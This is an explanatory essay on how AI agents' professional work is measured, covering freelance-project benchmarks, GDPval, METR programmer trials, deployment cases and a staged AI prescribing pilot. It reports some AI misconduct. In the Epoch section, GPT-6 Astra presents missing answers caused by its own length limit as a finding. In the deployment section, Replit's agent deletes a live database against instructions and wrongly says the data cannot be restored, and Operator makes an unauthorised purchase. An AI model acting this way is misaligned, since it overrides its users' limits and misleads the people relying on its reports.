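| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% |

The last three figures come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which also gives 17.9% for the previous version, Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2's score corresponds to about 99 of the 240 projects, with a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. Its lead over the other models is far too large to be due to chance, but Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are only about one project apart.

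Better elicitation also contributed to the rise. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published by the Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations that run the index, describes the improvements made by the time of Fable 5. Each agent got a virtual computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent inspected the work as a demanding client would, and the first revised it until the second agent approved it or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, compared with a median human price of $200.

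The index's makers also tried to replace the human judges with an AI agent. They calibrated it on earlier models, where it accepted about 3% of the work, as people had. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people accepted only 6.25%, so people had rejected at least 65% of the work it accepted. For one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, and delivered it with a crude 3D model that looked nothing like the picture. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice the mismatch, and agents still operate such software badly.

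The Center for AI Safety found that models did about as well on index projects that took the professional a long time as on short ones, or slightly better, so it could not calculate a time horizon. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. METR's method works because longer tasks in its suite are harder for AI, and that does not hold for freelance work in general.

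At a rate of 41.3%, a client who gave Fable 5.2 one of these projects would have to reject the result more often than not. Human freelancers would not score 100% either, because a second competent designer would sometimes fall short of the first. The index also leaves out jobs that involve talking to the client or working in a team.

### GDPval and the meaning of a percentage

OpenAI published *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), another test of professional work, in the same month as the Remote Labor Index, and AI systems scored much higher on it. The test covers nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. Within them, it selects the occupations with the highest total wages among those that people do mostly on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work. For 220 tasks, other experts in the same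 occupation ranked unlabelled human and AI versions.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 projects, 23 categories of freelance work | 1,320 tasks, 44 occupations |
| Average human time | 28.9 hours | 7 hours |
| Best result, October 2025 | 2.5% | 47.6% |
| Later result | 41.3% (November 2026) | 70.9% (December 2025) |

The GDPval percentages give the share of comparisons in which the experts rated the AI's work at least as good as the person's. Claude Opus 4.1 initially had the best result. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) discusses the 70.9% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.2. More recent results are often given as chess-style ratings, which compare models with one another and cannot be converted into a share of tasks on which they match a professional. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led the version of GDPval run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, with a rating of 1890.

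Differences in task length probably don't explain the gap in October 2025, since longer projects on the Remote Labor Index were no harder for AI. The kind of work matters more. GDPval covers many file types, but its occupations produce a lot of reports, spreadsheets and slides, which language models handle well. Mazeika and colleagues deliberately included plenty of design, architecture, audio and video work in the Remote Labor Index. A client would probably reject a truncated video, while a report with a weak paragraph can still be better than a colleague's.

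Disagreement among GDPval's judges also raises low scores. Two human experts agreed on which version was better only 71% of the time. As a rough model, suppose each expert gives the correct verdict with probability c, independently of the other, and that there are only two possible verdicts. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

c² + (1 − c)² = 0.71, which gives c ≈ 0.82.

A model whose work was worse than the professional's on every task would still win about 18% of comparisons, because experts would be mistaken that often. A score as low as 2.5% would therefore be nearly impossible. Some disagreement is surely about taste, in which case neither expert is mistaken, but it affects the score in the same way. The correction is small near 50%, so it does not make the 47.6% a poor result.

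GDPval also supplies the full context of every task in the prompt. Patwardhan and colleagues note that workers often have to find out what the task is, and that models did worse when the prompt gave less context. They left out tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, a company's own software or conversations with other people. GDPval therefore tests whether a model can produce a good document once somebody has worked out which document is needed.

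The research organisation Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch AI marked the results against the standards it sets for employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but that every piece of work would have needed revision or been unacceptable. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' answers that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented the missing answers as a finding about those models.

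These two results are compatible because work usually has to meet all its requirements. If a task had ten independent requirements and a model met each one 65% of the time, it would meet all ten about 1% of the time. At 95% each, it would meet all ten about 60% of the time. Real requirements are not independent, but the example shows why scores that give partial credit can rise for years before anyone can hand a whole task to a model, and why success on whole tasks may then rise quickly.

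That has already happened with one of Epoch AI's tasks. Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch AI partly automated that step of its daily work and removed the task from the test. This is a sensible way to maintain a test of unsolved work, but it means that the published score leaves out a clear success. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have not reached the employee standard on the remaining tasks either, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

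On 8 November 2026, a reader commented on Hong and colleagues' article that the best agent on the Remote Labor Index had achieved 2.5%. That figure was over a year old, and Anthropic published the 41.3% result the next day.

### Trials with programmers

Tests of finished work do not show whether AI saves its users any time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 to measure this. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in established open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. The programmers chose the tasks, and METR then randomly assigned each one to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

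The programmers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%. In fact, AI had increased their working time by 19%. The size of the slowdown is uncertain because there were only 16 programmers, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%.

Random assignment makes this good evidence about these programmers and tools. However, the programmers were unusual in knowing a large project thoroughly, which left them less to gain from an assistant that did not, and the tools are now out of date. The gap between what the programmers believed and what was measured is probably the more lasting result, because someone who does a task with AI cannot observe how long it would have taken without it. Most people who report that AI saves them time have never timed comparable tasks without it.

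METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It included ten programmers from the first trial and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the returning programmers' working time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new programmers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, and METR regards the figures as very weak evidence about the true effect.

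The study had trouble because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who did, between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One participant avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it, and another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the rules.

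Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three, for an average saving of 21.5%. If the programmer withholds those three from the trial, it will measure a saving of only 5%. METR thinks this effect probably makes its estimates too low. Some participants also worked on something else while an agent was running, which makes their recorded times unreliable, but how this affects the result is less certain.

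METR believes that programmers were getting more help from AI by early 2026 than a year before, and it has tried other ways to measure this. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value, because building a dashboard ten times faster with AI adds little value if the project hardly needed one. The median respondent estimated that they did their tasks three times as fast with AI. The median estimate for the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times what it would have been without AI, depending on how the question was worded.

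The survey has the weakness that the first trial exposed. In retrospect, the median respondent thought that AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR was measuring a slowdown. Both findings could be right, because the survey respondents and the trial participants were different people with different jobs. But only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part in the survey, and METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the public output of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

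A third design gives everyone the same task, so participants cannot withhold tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of working time to speed up a program that further trains an AI model. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. This is good evidence that newer models help more on a task of this kind, where success can be timed. The pilot cannot show how much either model helps compared with working without AI, because every participant had it.

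### Successes and failures in deployment

Reports from everyday use describe projects too large for a trial. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. Claude converted about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days, supervised by one engineer. In *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), Engineer's Codex reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of code. One engineer, supported by a team, did most of the directing and estimated the AI bill at about $120,000.

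Projects like these suit AI agents especially well because the old program shows what the new one should do. Engineers can run both on the same inputs, investigate every difference, and keep using the old version until they are satisfied with the new one. The two cases show that agents can do very large pieces of work under these conditions, which few people would have believed in early 2025. The time saved is less certain. GitHub's engineer estimated that the rewrite would once have taken a whole team a year or two, but nobody did it that way for comparison. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude.

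In the failures mentioned at the start, people had much less chance to intervene. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's agent in July 2025 and had told it to make no changes without permission. He was supervising it by chat, but the agent had direct access to the live database and deleted its data before he could object. The agent then told him that the data could not be restored, but he tried anyway and recovered it. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, a safeguard that does not depend on the agent following instructions.

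In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at The Washington Post, asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen without his authorisation, for $31.43 including delivery and fees. OpenAI had said that Operator would ask for confirmation before buying anything. Fowler could easily see the mistake, but only after the purchase.

New York City's chatbot for business owners answered questions without anyone reviewing each answer. The Markup, a news organisation, reported in *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) that the chatbot wrongly said that employers could take a share of their workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash. Reporters could check these answers against the city's laws, but business owners who didn't know the law were both the most likely to rely on a wrong answer and the least able to recognise it.

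These cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many attempts were made in total. The cases that get publicity also tend to be extreme successes or failures. A company has little reason to announce that an agent spent a week on a rewrite and produced something unusable, and a newspaper has little reason to report that a chatbot correctly explained the rules on tips.

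Case reports are more useful for deciding which safeguards to install. A single deletion shows that an instruction in a chat window does not protect a database, and the Operator purchase shows that a promise to ask first does not prevent unapproved spending. In both cases, a technical barrier, such as a payment that needs a code from the user's phone, would have worked no matter how often the agent made mistakes.

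### Prescriptions in stages

A pilot in Utah shows how an organisation can start using a system before it knows the failure rate. On 5 October, an AI system from Nolla Health began writing initial prescriptions for acne treatments without a doctor's visit (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Utah had already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines, but a renewal repeats a decision that a doctor has already made.

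A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. For the next 400 patients, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

In the first stage, the physician can catch a bad prescription before it does harm. In the second, the patient may already be using the treatment, but someone will look at the case. In the third, most individual mistakes will go unnoticed, and the sample mainly shows whether the system as a whole is getting worse. Starting with acne creams limits the harm from those mistakes.

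By the 3/n rule, 100 prescriptions without an error would show with 95% confidence that the system makes serious errors in fewer than 3% of cases. After 500 error-free prescriptions, the limit would be 0.6%. A rate that high may be acceptable for a skin cream but not for a drug that can kill. Weekly samples detect problems slowly. In a hypothetical example where the system made mistakes in 1% of cases and physicians checked 20 prescriptions a week, they would have an 18% chance of seeing a mistake in any given week and would wait more than five weeks on average for the first.

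The calculation assumes that the physicians notice errors and later patients resemble the first 500. A physician who has approved 90 sensible prescriptions in a row may read the next ten less carefully. An advertising campaign could bring in patients with rarer skin conditions that look like acne. Physicians would also have to review refusals to find patients whom the system should have treated but turned away.

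Even so, the pilot avoids much of the guesswork that follows an impressive demonstration. Utah's regulators collect evidence from the system's work with real patients and relax supervision as that evidence accumulates, rather than trusting the system as they would a doctor who had passed the usual exams.

### Why the effects are uneven

Agents now finish projects that take a professional days, yet the measured effects on organisations are often small. Part of the explanation is the cost of checking. Suppose a task takes a person T hours, an agent does it acceptably with probability p, and briefing the agent and checking its work take c hours. If the person does the task from scratch whenever the agent fails, the expected time is

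c + (1 − p)T,

which is less than T only if c < pT. For a Remote Labor Index project of median length, 11.5 hours, an agent with a 2.5% success rate saves time only if briefing and checking take less than 17 minutes. At 41.3% the limit is about four and three-quarter hours, so trying the agent first is often worthwhile even though it usually fails. The index's judges needed only 11 minutes per project on average, but they had a professional's version beside them, which a client does not.

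Failures that the checker misses can reverse the result. Suppose that one bad result in five gets past the client and that each costs 100 hours to put right later. With an agent that succeeds 41.3% of the time, the expected time is

c + 0.587 × (0.8 × 11.5 + 0.2 × 100) ≈ c + 17 hours,

so the client would do better without the agent, however quick the checking. An organisation with good tests and one without them can therefore get opposite results from the same model, and both can report them honestly.

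Checking AI output can also delay other people. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied records of 300 million work events at 718 companies between January 2021 and March 2026. They compared changes at companies that had adopted AI coding tools with changes over the same period at companies that had not yet adopted them. After companies adopted coding agents, their programmers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review. But the number of tasks and projects they completed did not rise by a statistically significant amount, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%.

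Code review appears to be the main bottleneck. Reviews took longer and included more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. This is consistent with METR's study, in which maintainers rejected many patches that had passed their tests. Suppose a change needs four hours of writing, three of review and three of other work. An agent halves the writing time, but its code takes an extra hour to review. The total falls from ten hours to nine, so doubling the speed of writing makes the whole job only about 11% faster.

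The study is observational, and companies that adopted agents early may have differed from the rest in ways the comparison missed. Completed tasks are also an imperfect measure of output. Companies might have taken on larger tasks, for example, although Chen and Stratton found no sign of this when they used software to estimate task length. Their data end before the strongest current models were released.

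Missing context is another obstacle, and a more capable model does not automatically remove it. An agent may write an excellent report on the wrong question because nobody told it what was decided in last week's meeting. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers the newest model close to human experts on most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer, but adds that computer use is only one of many tasks in most jobs. A company can supply some of the missing context by writing down what its staff know, but that takes work and will happen faster in some places than in others.

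In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on the models. They accept that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. Earlier technologies offer some support for their argument. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, because businesses had to change their procedures and governments their rules.

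Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Epoch AI's results fit this, since the models did better at coding and data analysis than at design and judgement. The Remote Labor Index fits it less well, because much of its work is open-ended and people judge all of it, yet the best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. AI may still do worse on open-ended work, but it no longer scores near zero.

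Even AI companies, which have strong reasons to reorganise around their own products, disagree about how much they have gained. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress in October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This figure is hard to interpret because a contribution could be one sentence of guidance or a day of rewriting. But in an interview published by The News International in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

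METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and reached a different conclusion from DeepMind's October report. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimates Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. One would also expect AI research tools to show their largest effect on benchmarks with clear answers.

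These explanations for small effects predict different things. If unreliable models are the main obstacle, organisations should hand over a task soon after a model becomes good enough at it, as Epoch AI did with its charts. If organisational change is the main obstacle, companies that have used the same model for longer should benefit more from it, and a better model should make little immediate difference. Data like Chen and Stratton's could test this, because companies adopted agents at different times and many will have switched to the same new models on the same day.
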